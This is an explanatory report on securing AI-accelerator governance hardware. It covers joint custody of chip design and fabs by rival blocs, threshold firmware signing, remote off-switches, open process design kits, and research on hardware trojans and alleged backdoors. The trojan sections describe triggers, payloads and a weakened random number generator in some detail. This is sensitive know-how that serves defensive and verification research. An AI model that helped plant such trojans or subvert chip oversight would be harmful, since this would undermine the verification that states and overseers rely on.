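Adding foundries doesn't change who controls a chip's design, keys and updates. Suppose Nvidia designed a security chip and had TSMC, Samsung and Intel each make a third of the supply. A trojan planted by one foundry would reach only a third of the chips. But every chip would install any firmware signed by Nvidia, so a government able to compel Nvidia could alter all of them through an ordinary update.

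Attestation has the same weak point. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential audits of AI models, nobody can rely on the chips' reports if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to vouch for them. This is true whichever foundry made the chips.

In the earlier example, requiring two foundries' chips to agree cut the chance of an undetected false result from 5 to 0.25 percent. If one company signs the firmware for both, and there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker controls that company, the chance of an undetected false result rises to 5.2 percent, and adding foundries cannot bring it below 5 percent.

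Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states share control instead. An international body would set the standard for flexHEG security chips and oversee their production. These chips sit beside accelerators and provide evidence of how the accelerators' owners use them. The plan works best with a few blocs, ideally two, whose members trust one another but not members of other blocs.

### Custody from design to delivery

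Shared control would begin with the design. Engineers from every bloc would review it together, and someone would have to justify each choice to all of them, because a backdoor can look like an arbitrary technical decision. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that depends on two constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. In a joint review, the other side could have insisted on constants that nobody had chosen.

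The fab then has to print the approved design and nothing else. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking some of the manufacturing machines to that design, so that making any other would require authorization from the international body's representative. A stricter version would require a signature from every bloc. The masks would need similar protection. Foundries routinely distort the shapes on masks as a correction, so each bloc would have to repeat the corrections on the approved layout and compare the results. Doing so would require the foundry's correction rules, which are valuable secrets.

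At least one observer from each bloc would be in the fab at all times, backed by cameras and strict access controls. The fab's staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. The observers would be useful mainly for guarding the masks, machine settings and records. They would not see a trojan, because modern fabs move wafers between closed machines in sealed boxes.

Someone other than the manufacturer would test the finished chips, and a random draw would decide which test site received which chips, so that a dishonest fab could not send a bad batch to a friendly tester. The blocs would also have to share control of the draw. Each could commit to a secret number by publishing its hash before revealing it, as Myst's chips do, and the sum of the numbers would decide the draw.

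The chips would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging, and a second draw would assign finished devices to customers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of the devices' public keys. Outsiders could then compare the tables, whereas today they depend on the manufacturer's register. After delivery, inspectors could check the devices' logs for unexplained periods without power, when an owner might have tampered with the hardware.

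To get an altered chip through, an attacker would have to corrupt the machines while observers watched, rig the draw so that the batch went to a compromised test site, and then hope that the final inspection sample missed it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be so hard that attackers would look for another way in. They also want authorized teams, including intelligence agencies, to attack the process regularly and earn rewards for succeeding. Their confidence is plausible, but no one has tested it at a fab run this way. The later checks all compare chips with the approved design, so they would miss any design flaw that had passed the joint review.

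### A signing key that no country holds

Honest manufacture would help little if one country could later replace the firmware. The simplest protection is to give each of $n$ countries its own private key and store all the public keys on the chip. A country approves an update by signing a hash of the new firmware. The chip ignores unknown signers and duplicate signatures, and installs the update only if at least $k$ countries have signed. Petrie and Aarne suggest a higher $k$ for replacing the whole system than for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. An update could also change the list of signers, and that should probably require the most signatures.

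Alternatively, the countries can create a single key together without ever assembling it. Suppose any two of three countries should be able to sign. Each country $i$ picks a random line, $f_i(x) = a_i + b_ix$, and privately sends each country $j$ the value $f_i(j)$. Country $j$ adds the three values meant for it, including its own, to get $F(j)$, where $F$ is the sum of the three lines. The private key is $F(0) = a_1+a_2+a_3$, which nobody calculates. Each country also publishes $a_iG$, where $G$ is a public point as in Myst, and the sum of these three results is the public key.

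One point on a line reveals nothing about where the line crosses the axis, but two points are enough:

$$F(0) = 2F(1) - F(2).$$

Countries 1 and 2 can therefore sign by using $2F(1)$ and $-F(2)$ as their shares, much as the chips in Myst use theirs, without showing them to each other. All the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. For a quorum of $k$, the countries replace the lines with polynomials of degree $k-1$. A real system also needs checks to catch a country that sends inconsistent values.

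Separate signatures suit a treaty better in one respect, because they show which governments approved an update, whereas a signature from the shared key looks the same whoever took part. But the shared key takes up less space on the chip, which needs to store only one public key and check one signature.

### The internet's key ceremonies

A similar arrangement already protects the Domain Name System, the directory that translates internet names into numeric addresses. Computers can check that its answers are genuine by following a chain of signatures up to a single key for the root zone, the top level of the directory. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps that key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites in California and Virginia.

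About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the sites. Trusted volunteers from several countries give access to the smart cards that switch on the module, and at least three of the site's seven must take part. They follow a published script while a camera streams the event. The module then signs the working keys of Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone.

The system kept working during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ICANN had to hold ceremonies with the volunteers attending only remotely. ICANN later bought new security modules, which required a new root key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends, describes how Verisign and ICANN worked together on the replacement. ICANN published the new key in January 2025, and the software that checks signatures had to observe it for 30 days before trusting it automatically. According to IANA's *Trust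 Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key was due to take over on October 11, 2026. That is 21 months after publication, and AI chips would need a faster way to replace a stolen key.

The scripts, witnesses and spare site would work well for AI chips, but the legal arrangement would not. Both sites are in the United States and ICANN is an American corporation, so the foreign volunteers offer more protection against a dishonest employee than against the US government. The complete key also exists inside each module, so everyone has to trust the module's manufacturer. Rival states would do better to keep shares of a split key on their own territory.

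The root key is also less contentious than control over AI chips would be. Hardly anyone gains if the internet's directory stops working, and anyone who runs a computer that checks the signatures can choose to trust a different key. A state might gain a great deal by stopping a rival's accelerators, and their owners would not be able to switch to another key.

### Three ways to share a design

Rival blocs also have to decide whose security chip and enclosure to use. Aarne and Petrie describe three approaches.

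| Approach | What each bloc has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One design that all blocs accept | The joint review | A flaw that reviewers miss affects every device |
| Two rival chips that must agree | Its own chip and the circuit that compares them | Either bloc can stop the device |
| Each bloc builds the enclosure for the other's chips | That the other bloc can't exploit its enclosure from outside | Unsuitable for the security chip itself |

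The blocs could base a common design on an existing one, which would be quicker than creating a new one. But commercial security chips are often tightly integrated with the rest of a company's proprietary hardware, and their designers work to tight deadlines and usually plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips, avoid some of these problems. A sufficiently suspicious government might still insist on a new, jointly designed chip.

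Requiring two rival chips to agree, as in the version described earlier, needs the least cooperation but lets either bloc stop the device.

If the two blocs swapped enclosures, an American bloc would seal the accelerators that a Chinese bloc uses, and vice versa. Each would want to build an enclosure that the other could not open without being noticed. The builder might leave itself a secret way in, but would have trouble using it without access to the rival's data centers. Swapping the security chips would be much riskier, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc shut down the other's accelerators.

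The blocs could use different approaches for different parts. Aarne and Petrie think an existing design may be good enough for the firmware and the chip's logic, since engineers can check these after the fact, partly by mathematical proof. They favor a new joint design for the enclosure, because nobody can yet prove mathematically that an enclosure will resist tampering.

### Vetoes and deadlock

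If every major power has to approve each change to the rules, none can turn the rules against another. But the most risk-tolerant government then decides how strict the rules are, because it can veto anything stricter. Requiring only $k$ of $n$ votes makes decisions easier, but it lets the other members overrule any state that holds $n-k$ votes or fewer, for example by voting to slow down the type of chip that state mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to demand a veto.

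Deadlock between the governments could do more harm than a bad rule. Aarne and Petrie would make each firmware update expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners couldn't stay on old versions. If the governments failed to agree on the next update, every device would lock. A country that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign the update and wait for its rivals' data centers to stop.

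Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group of governments, such as a majority, extend the current update. The right number of signatures is hard to choose. If one were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. If a majority of three had to sign, any two could coerce the third. Chips could report which version they were running, but a government might claim that some had gone missing in transit.

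Devices could also fall back on basic rules that always allow small computations. This would make deadlock less harmful, but Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback rules without the users' cooperation.

A member might also decide to break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model this as a choice between cooperation, worth 1 to each side, and a race to build powerful AI. Winning the race is worth $U$, and losing it or ending in catastrophe is worth nothing. If $p$ is the chance of catastrophe and $w$ is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins when there is no catastrophe, both sides do better to cooperate when

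$$U(1-p)w < 1.$$

With $U = 1.5$ and $p = 0.1$, cooperation is stable if $w$ is below 0.74. Rules built into the chips could raise $w$, because a country that disabled them on its own chips would gain a lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. The result depends heavily on $U$, which nobody can measure.

### The power to disable chips

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits into an AI chip, each of which would halt part of the chip unless it had recently received a signed license. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 percent of the area of an Nvidia H100. The public keys used to check the licenses would be part of the wiring, so nobody could change them after manufacture, even if the matching private keys were stolen.

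A thief with the private keys could issue unlimited licenses, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends a quorum to guard against theft and backups in distant places to guard against loss. Licenses should last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. The flexHEG design by Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct system separate from the security chip so that nobody could trigger self-destruction remotely.

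These precautions leave open who should have the power to disable chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the main objection political, since many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. One option is to let a chip run if any one of several major states licenses it, so that it stops only if all of them refuse. But each major state could license its own chips, so the arrangement would restrain thieves and smaller countries much more than the states that created it.

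### Trade secrets and the number of fabs

Observers would learn about the chip designs and manufacturing methods they inspect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a few experts from each country examine chip designs under strict rules against leaks. A leading-edge fab's methods would be harder to protect. The US government has spent years trying to keep advanced chipmaking out of China, and would be reluctant to let Chinese observers watch TSMC make accelerators. The blocs could avoid much of this problem by jointly overseeing only the security chips, which they could make on an older process with fewer valuable secrets.

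Shared control is also easier with fewer fabs, because each new site needs its own observers, cameras and locked machines. Like Belfield, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on concentrated production in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), their plan to track every new AI chip. Aarne and Petrie mention an option that might help, which is to spread production deliberately so that no bloc could make advanced chips without the others. A bloc that left the agreement would then lose its supply, but any bloc could also cut off everyone else's.

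### How ready the parts are

Scher and Thiergart estimate that countries could begin inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs in less than a year, while tamper-proof chips would take one to five years and flexHEGs two to five. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six included tracking chip production, but only three included inspecting fabs.

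The cryptography is the easiest part, since manufacturers already sign firmware and Petrie and Aarne's procedure for counting signatures fits on a page. They think an outside project could develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million, with deployment in two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing hardware.

Ansari is more cautious about the next step, in which several governments would have to approve each large training run before it started. Ansari rates this as speculative, found no prototype, and lists basic open questions, such as who the signatories should be and what happens when one doesn't respond. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure controls inside accelerators, and another four years to get them into enough machines. Ansari fears that chipmaking will become less concentrated in the meantime,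 making the controls harder to impose. TSMC's share of the foundry market was still rising in mid-2026, so there may be more time than Ansari fears, although China is working to build its own supply.

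## The case for open process design kits

An inspector who takes a chip apart needs its layout to compare it against, and rival governments that review a design together need to see the same file. The secrecy agreements around process design kits (PDKs) usually prevent designers from sharing the layout in either case. Since 2020 a few foundries have published their kits, and supporters of open hardware want others to do the same.

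### What a kit contains and what secrecy prevents

Benini, Gürkaynak and Wallentowitz (2026) explain in *Democratizing Silicon*, a talk on open chip design, that a kit contains a description of each layer of the chip as well as the design rules and transistor models. Software uses the layers' thickness and insulating properties to calculate how much the wiring will slow a signal.

Most kits also come with a library of standard cells. Each cell has a description of its logic, timing tables, an outline showing where wires may connect, and the full geometry of its transistors. Verification files let software check that a finished layout obeys the design rules and that the circuit in it matches the netlist.

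According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry*, foundries kept every commercially relevant process design kit under a secrecy agreement until 2019. Such agreements can also restrict what researchers share with each other, as Benini's group at ETH Zürich has found. In 2016 the group designed a clock generator, a small circuit that nearly every fast chip needs, and it has since adapted the circuit to at least five processes from 65 nm to 7 nm. Other researchers keep asking for it, but before sharing it the group may need permission from the foundry, the owner of the standard cells and the vendor of the design software. This takes six months on average, and the group has to start again for each new recipient.

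These agreements restricted even the talk's own slides. The slides give the dimensions of one logic cell from an open 130 nm kit as 5.76 by 4.22 micrometers. For the equivalent cell from a closed 22 nm kit, they show only the letters YY and ZZ. The same restriction prevents researchers from publishing a layout that contains a million such cells.

### From SkyWater to ICsprout

Google and SkyWater Technology, an American foundry, released the first open kit for a working production process in 2020, as Hackaday's *Creating a Custom ASIC with the First Open Source PDK* (2020) reported. Cypress Semiconductor had developed the kit's 130 nm process, which first came to market around 2001, according to *Google, SkyWater Release Production Dev Kit*. Google then paid to manufacture 360 open designs it chose from more than 600 submissions.

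GlobalFoundries followed in August 2022 with a 180 nm kit for microcontrollers. Google (2022) announced it under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and modify the files, even commercially. Benini and colleagues point out that the process handles high voltages and uses 500 nm transistors, which are larger than its name suggests. IHP, a German research institute with its own fab, later opened a 130 nm kit. According to Halfacree's *Google, SkyWater, Efabless Announce a New Open-Silicon PDK*, a 90 nm kit from SkyWater seemed likely to come next, with $15 million from the US Defense Department. That kit does not appear in Benini and colleagues' 2026 list of open kits.

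The smallest node with an open kit is now 55 nm. ICsprout, a foundry that the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University founded in 2021, published the kit in October 2025. One of its stated motives was to spare Chinese designers "the influence of overseas open-source tapeout policies" (a tapeout is the release of a finished layout for manufacture). The kit is only a preview, and ICsprout forbids its use for commercial mass production. The first release also left out the cells' full geometry, according to ECOS Team's *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025). Outside designers can place and connect the cells but cannot see the transistors in them. In April 2026 Benini and colleagues called practical designs on this process "still a bit far away".

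Kits exist for much smaller nodes, but they are not open in the same sense. ASAP7, an academic kit for teaching and research, models a 7 nm process that no fab runs. The Belgian research center imec offers kits for a future 2 nm process, but SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, notes that users have to sign a license agreement.

In *Open-Source Chip Design*, Wallentowitz (2025) told the OECD that an open kit between 65 and 28 nm "would be a game changer". More than 300 people have signed an open letter on the subject. ICsprout's kit is in that range and could meet this need if the foundry completes it and allows production.

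### Shared production after Efabless

Masks are expensive, so small customers share a wafer and split the cost. An American company, Efabless, organized most of these shared runs for the open kits until it closed in early 2025. It cited "funding challenges", according to Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear*. Tiny Tapeout, a service that combines many hobbyists' and students' designs on one chip, had one batch still in SkyWater's fab and another waiting for packaging, as it reported in *Efabless shuts down*.

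Several organizations have taken over. ChipFoundry, whose founders include Efabless's Mohamed Kassem, offers runs on SkyWater's 130 nm process. ChipFoundry (2025) announced that September that it had bought Efabless's patents and technology. According to Tiny Tapeout, it goes ahead with a run only if customers take at least half the places. The design software company Cadence also offers runs at SkyWater. Tim Ansell, who started Google's free runs, founded wafer.space in Singapore to offer runs on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. FOSSi Foundation's *ORConf 2026* (2026), a conference program, lists a talk on wafer.space's first two runs. The third is open to buyers until December 9, 2026, and wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing* advertised 1,000 of the smallest dies for $2,000 to those who ordered early. IHP runs its own process, but it limits free places to non-economic work such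 as teaching and research, according to slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM.

Efabless's failure tested how well open kits protect supply. Tiny Tapeout could resubmit some of its stranded designs to Cadence's run because the designs and the run used the same public SkyWater kit. But if SkyWater itself had closed, those layouts would have been useless, since no other foundry runs its process.

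### What openness adds to security

According to Bellemare, the user of a security chip has to trust both that the design is secure and that the factory followed it. Open kits help people check each of these.

An outsider can check the design by running the public code through the same software with the same kit and seeing whether the published layout comes out. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) argues that a design anyone can reproduce without proprietary tools would let third parties verify it step by step. This would get around a problem that Baker and colleagues left open, which is how to match a layout to its design code. The tools need checking as well. OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* notes that anyone can search open design software for code that would insert a trojan, but they cannot search Cadence's or Synopsys's software.

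Benini's group has shown that chips designed with open code, tools and kits need not be trivial. Its Basilisk chip, made with IHP's open kit, covers 34 mm², about five times the area of earlier chips of this kind, and runs Linux, though at only 62 MHz.

With an open cell library, anyone can also search for look-alike cells of the kind Dorschel and colleagues found, before a chip is manufactured, and publish a list of cells to avoid. Outsiders can also replace the foundry's cells with their own, as the title of *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130nm Developed by Students* (2026) suggests.

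Public files give inspectors a reference for checking the manufactured chip. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has done a modest version of this check. He photographed his Baochip-1x security chip in infrared light, counted the memory blocks, and reports on his blog, bunniestudios, that the number matches the public source code. A hidden extra block would have been easy to see. A full layout would let an inspector with an electron microscope check every cell. The open processes are all older than the 28 nm process on which Puschner and colleagues began to miss changes.

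Openness also makes it easier to rebuild a chip elsewhere. VexRiscv, an open processor design, is in both a German security chip made at IHP on 130 nm and Huang's chip made at TSMC on 22 nm. *Open Se Cura* describes parts of another open security design on 16 nm. The logic can therefore move between closed processes too. With an open kit, the owner can also prepare a second layout and let others review it before approaching the second foundry.

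### Objections and replies

Designers can use a published kit to learn what a fab will accept, but not to prove what it made. Huang acknowledged this in a 2022 post on bunniestudios, where he wrote that someone could swap a chip at any point between the foundry and the user, and that Efabless's standard package made this particularly easy. Even an honest fab changes the layout. IHP, for example, used its proprietary software to fill empty areas of the German chip with metal, so the fab printed shapes that were not in the designers' file.

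The reply is that openness makes inspection possible but doesn't replace it. Huang also suggests cheaper tests that need only the public code. A tester can feed the same random inputs to a block of the chip and to a simulation of it, and compare the outputs. The tester can also speed the block up until it fails. Extra circuitry slows the wires it taps, so a block that fails in an unexpected place may contain a trojan. These tests limit what an attacker can hide but can't rule out a trojan.

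IHP (2025) has proposed a model fab that would open its machine recipes and data flows as well as its process design kit. Outsiders could then check the records for inconsistencies. Unless they had observers in the fab, they would still have to trust it to record what it did.

The second objection is that each kit fits only one process, so even IHP's 130 nm fab could not use a layout drawn for SkyWater's. Software can redraw ordinary logic fairly quickly, but engineers have to redesign memory, clock generators and random number generators because these depend on the electrical details of the process. Each new layout then needs its own review and test chips. Closed kits have the same problems and also require months of negotiation over who may see the files. Moving a design to another fab is still expensive with open kits, but less so than with closed ones.

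Public files also help attackers. With published design code, a foundry can skip most of the reverse engineering it would need to aim a trojan at a particular function. The foundry learns nothing new from a published kit, because it wrote the kit. Publishing design code is therefore more dangerous than publishing the kit, at least when the foundry is the suspect.

Supporters answer with Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Rizzo, in *Open-Source Silicon*, applies it to chips and argues that buyers can verify an open design but must trust the vendor of a closed one. The principle is convincing against outsiders who study a finished chip, but less so against a factory that can change the chip. Against such a factory, the case for openness depends on whether inspectors gain more from the files than the attacker does.

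Huang thinks secrecy makes sense for military hardware, where distribution is tightly controlled and even a short delay for the enemy may matter. Phones and bank cards are different because they go to millions of people, some of them hostile. A chip that monitors compliance with an AI treaty would be more like a bank card, since the state under suspicion would have it in its own data centers.

A reader soon found a possible weakness in the Baochip-1x's public code. In a comment on bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, the reader wrote that an encryption circuit seemed to use a defense against power analysis that researchers had shown in 2005 to be weak. Huang replied that he had neither designed nor reviewed the circuit and that the reader could well be right. Buyers of a closed chip might not have learned of such a weakness for years, but anyone planning an attack could read the comment too.

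Certification rules can penalize this kind of openness. As Huang understands Common Criteria, a standard that many banks and governments rely on, a flaw counts as more serious if public code makes it easier to find. An open chip may therefore score worse than a closed chip with the same flaw.

### Three security chips

No security chip here is open all the way from code to factory and also ready for wide use.

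| | OpenTitan | HEP | Baochip-1x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Supplied by Nuvoton | IHP, 130 nm | TSMC, 22 nm |
| Open | Design code, test code, reference firmware | Design code, most tools and, from the third chip, the kit | Code for all parts that compute on data, startup software |
| Closed | Physical layout, analog parts, kit | Some final checks and the metal fill, in the first chips | Kit, layout, internal bus, USB and analog parts |
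| Stage | Production since 2025 | Research prototype | First production runs in 2026 |

Google and its partners began OpenTitan in 2018 because the security chips they could buy were partly or wholly closed to inspection. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced chips for Chromebooks first and data centers soon after. Anyone can review the logic, but Rizzo explains that a company turning it into a product has to add the analog circuits and the foundry-specific work itself. Outsiders therefore have to trust Nuvoton and the fab with the steps where someone could plant a trojan. Because the foundry-specific work is separate, open logic can also be made on the newest nodes. I-Connect007 reports that Pavona, a 2026 collection of open designs from the standards body GlobalPlatform, includes a security block that TSMC has made on its 3 nm process.

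The German project HEP went furthest toward full openness. Henkes, Reith and colleagues describe its chip, which stores keys and encrypts data, in *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*. They made the first two versions with IHP's closed design kit, because the open one did not exist when they started, and used the open kit for the third. Because the VexRiscv processor's code is public, they could check it mathematically, and they found several bugs that have since been fixed.

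The HEP chip also shows the limits of an old process. Its 256 kilobytes of memory take up 10.2 of its 11.5 mm², and its target speed is 25 MHz. It has no permanent memory or trustworthy random number generator, because the team found no suitable open components. As a result, it can't create its own key or keep one when the power is off, so it can't yet sign attestation reports without help. The team hopes to add a random number generator and permanent fuses in a later project.

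Cramium, a startup, made the opposite compromise. It asked Huang for advice on a 22 nm security chip, and he agreed on condition that the chip include an open processor beside the closed one from Arm. The Baochip-1x, now on sale, appears to be the result, although Huang names a different company, Crossbar, as its main designer. It has eight times as much working memory as HEP's chip, 14 times the target speed, permanent memory and a random number generator. Huang compares its closed parts to wires, because data should come out of them unchanged, but he concedes that he can't rule out a backdoor in them.

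Huang went ahead without an open kit because he thought buyers wouldn't pay for one. He imagined buyers choosing between a fully open chip on an old process for $200 and a mostly open 22 nm chip for $5, and expected nearly all of them to take the cheaper one. He is probably right about phones and hardware wallets. But $200 is only 0.5 percent of the price of a $40,000 accelerator, and a tenth of what Aarne and Petrie expect security measures to cost. For AI hardware, speed and missing components are bigger obstacles than price.

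### The distance to AI accelerators

Basilisk contains the equivalent of 2.7 million simple logic gates, or about 320,000 transistors per square millimeter at four transistors per gate. The most advanced processes fit over 100 million. An accelerator that takes up 800 mm² on one of those processes would cover about a quarter of a square meter at Basilisk's density, which is more than three wafers. It would also run far more slowly and use far more power. A 55 nm process would narrow the gap but still leave it very large.

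Open software is closer to the leading edge than open kits are. Companies have used OpenROAD's tools for commercial chips down to 12 nm, and Benini's group is preparing a large 22 nm chip with open tools. But the group still has to use a closed kit. Foundries have little reason to publish a kit for a process whose details their rivals want to see. Huang estimates that it could take more than a decade before anyone can sell competitive ordinary embedded processors made entirely with open tools and kits. His estimate does not cover accelerators.

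The remaining option is to put a small open security chip beside a closed accelerator. It could hold keys, check firmware signatures and count licenses, none of which needs much speed. The strongest version of flexHEG also requires inspecting everything that enters and leaves the accelerator, and such a chip would be too slow for that. Basilisk's link to other chips carries 77 megabytes per second, while an Nvidia H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs, over 10,000 times as much. A faster chip made on a closed process would have to handle that traffic.

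Open kits would suit rival states rather well for the slower jobs. SkyWater is in the United States, IHP in Germany and ICsprout in China, so each bloc could build the same public design at home and let the other compare samples with the published layout. First, ICsprout would have to publish its cells' geometry and allow volume production, and someone would have to design open random number generators and permanent memory for each process.

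Even then, the security chip would depend on its connection to the accelerator. A reader of Huang's 2022 post pointed out that the wires between a security chip and a large processor are exposed. Encrypting the traffic would protect it, but the accelerator would then need its own secret to prove its identity, and that secret would sit in closed silicon. An altered accelerator could use the genuine secret and still report false results, which the open chip would sign. An open security chip can therefore protect the keys and the firmware checks, but the accelerator's results need separate protection.

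## Could a foundry secretly alter a chip?

Vetted fabs, microscope inspections and duplicate chips are expensive, and whether they are worth the money depends on how likely tampering is. Researchers have shown that a foundry could alter a chip in ways that ordinary tests miss. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a foundry has done so. Most attackers have easier options, though these are less useful against chips that rival states design to monitor each other.

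Most trojans have a trigger, which keeps them inactive during testing, and a payload, which does the harm. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, an article on defenses against hardware backdoors, describes triggers that wait for a set time, one secret input or a sequence of inputs. The payload either sends out extra information or corrupts data. A trojan with no trigger is always active, so testers will probably notice it unless its effects look normal.

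### Altered doping

Chipmakers add traces of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, so that each part of a transistor conducts as it should. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed trojans that change only the doping of existing transistors. They add no wires or transistors, so the visible layout stays the same. The researchers tested two examples in simulation but did not manufacture a chip.

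One example weakened a random number generator based on Intel's. The generator should produce unpredictable 128-bit numbers, which computers use as keys. With the trojan, each number depended on only 32 unpredictable bits. An attacker who knew the rest could find a key by trying about 4.3 billion possibilities. At a billion guesses per second, that takes roughly four seconds, compared with about $10^{22}$ years for a sound generator. The numbers still looked random to anyone else and passed the statistical tests published by NIST, the US standards agency. Becker and colleagues also designed the trojan to pass the generator's built-in self-test.

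The other example altered an encryption circuit so that its power use leaked the key. An attacker who knew what to look for could read the key from simulated power measurements, but the common attacks the researchers tried worked no better than they had before the change.

Becker and colleagues thought that finding such changes in a large design with a microscope was impractical. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) soon showed that an electron microscope can reveal the doping. Sugawara's team tested this on a real chip that used the same principle to hinder copying. But inspectors have to photograph a deeper layer, which takes up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring.

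A laser might detect altered doping without destroying the chip. In *LAT-UP*, Parvin, Goli and colleagues simulated scanning a chip through its back while varying its supply voltage. Transistors with altered doping reflected the light differently from normal ones. Inspectors would need the original design for comparison, but not a chip they already trusted. Real measurements would be noisier than simulated ones.

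### A trigger the size of one gate

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) went further and manufactured a processor containing a trojan, using a 65 nm process. The trojan's trigger is an analog circuit that stores a little electric charge each time a certain signal switches. Ordinary programs rarely switch that signal, so the charge leaks away. A program written to set off the trojan switches the signal fast enough for the charge to build up, and the trojan then gives that program full control of the processor.

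The attack worked on all ten chips the researchers tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary test programs never set it off. The trigger can be as small as a single gate, while a digital version took 91 standard cells. In simulation, the trigger used at most half a microwatt, too little to stand out from the processor's normal changes in power use.

These results are strong evidence that small trojans work in real silicon, but weaker evidence about what a foundry could do. Yang and colleagues chose the processor and drew its layout, so they knew where the signals they needed were. A foundry would start with only the layout, but they argue that it could recover the netlist with standard software and then simulate the chip to find suitable signals. That is plausible for a small processor with public design code, but much harder for an accelerator with tens of billions of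 transistors. Neither the doping study nor A2 used a manufacturing process close to the 3 and 4 nm ones used for today's accelerators.

Later work also found ways to catch this trojan. In *R2D2* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues gave a processor an alarm that counts how often selected signals switch. In simulation, the alarm detected a similar trojan before the trojan could act. They also had SMIC make a proof-of-concept chip. But the alarm protects only the signals its designer selects, and a dishonest foundry could disable it. The laser method detected the trigger in simulation because the trigger adds a circuit where the design has none. Electron microscopes should be able to find it too, at least on older processes, since Puschner and colleagues found every cell that had been added in place of filler.

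### The record of alleged cases

The best-documented case concerns the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable chip that the American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, sold for military and other uses. In 2012 Skorobogatov and Woods, in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported that the silicon contained a hidden means of access, which no software update could remove. They extracted the key and said that anyone who had it could disable the chip's security, reprogram the chip or permanently damage it.

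Microsemi replied that the chip had "no designed feature" for getting around a user's security, according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). The company also said that customers needed a passcode to reach the internal test mode, New Electronics reported. Some people online took the finding as proof that Chinese manufacturers had planted a backdoor in an American chip. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denied ever claiming this and wrote that Microsemi had since confirmed that the backdoor was the factory's test interface. So the weakness was real, but it seems to have been part of the chip's design rather than added by a foundry.

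The most famous allegation is much less certain. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden chips the size of a grain of rice on motherboards from the server maker Supermicro. The hardware was reportedly meant for US military and intelligence agencies and for companies such as Apple (Meyer, 2018, *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware*). Apple and Amazon denied the story, and the US Department of Homeland Security disputed it. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of motherboards and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware" (Fortune, 2018).

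Bloomberg repeated and extended its claims in 2021. According to DCD's summary, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had found in 2010 that secret chips were causing thousands of its servers to send data to China, and that US officials had kept quiet to learn what the hackers wanted. Supermicro (2021) replied that no customer or government agency had ever told it of finding such a chip. The National Security Agency said it could not confirm the incident.

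Supermicro tested only a sample of boards, so it could easily have missed a few meant for particular targets. But Bloomberg's claims rest largely on what people said they had seen or heard in briefings, and nobody has given outsiders one of the chips to examine. Even if Bloomberg was right, someone added parts to a circuit board, which doesn't require a foundry to change the circuit inside another company's chip.

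The same applies to a more recent report, Antipov (2026), *В кошельках Trezor также обнаружены шпионские чипы*, which said that spy chips had been found in Trezor wallets, which store cryptocurrency keys. According to Antipov, the manufacturer had denied the problem despite receiving evidence two months earlier. Anyone who can open a device on its way to the buyer may be able to add a part to it.

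There is also an old rumor that a trojan disabled a Syrian air-defense radar during an airstrike. Myst's developers mention it in *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips*, a post on Bentham's Gaze from about 2017, but they found no case of anyone detecting malicious circuitry in a military or commercial chip. Investigators had traced every discovered "trojan" to firmware, and most were honest mistakes, such as a test interface that the manufacturer forgot to disable.

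The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because few buyers examine chips transistor by transistor and an intelligence agency that found a trojan might keep it secret. According to the post, anyone skilled enough to insert a trojan could also make it look like a manufacturing error.

### What a trojan could do to an accelerator

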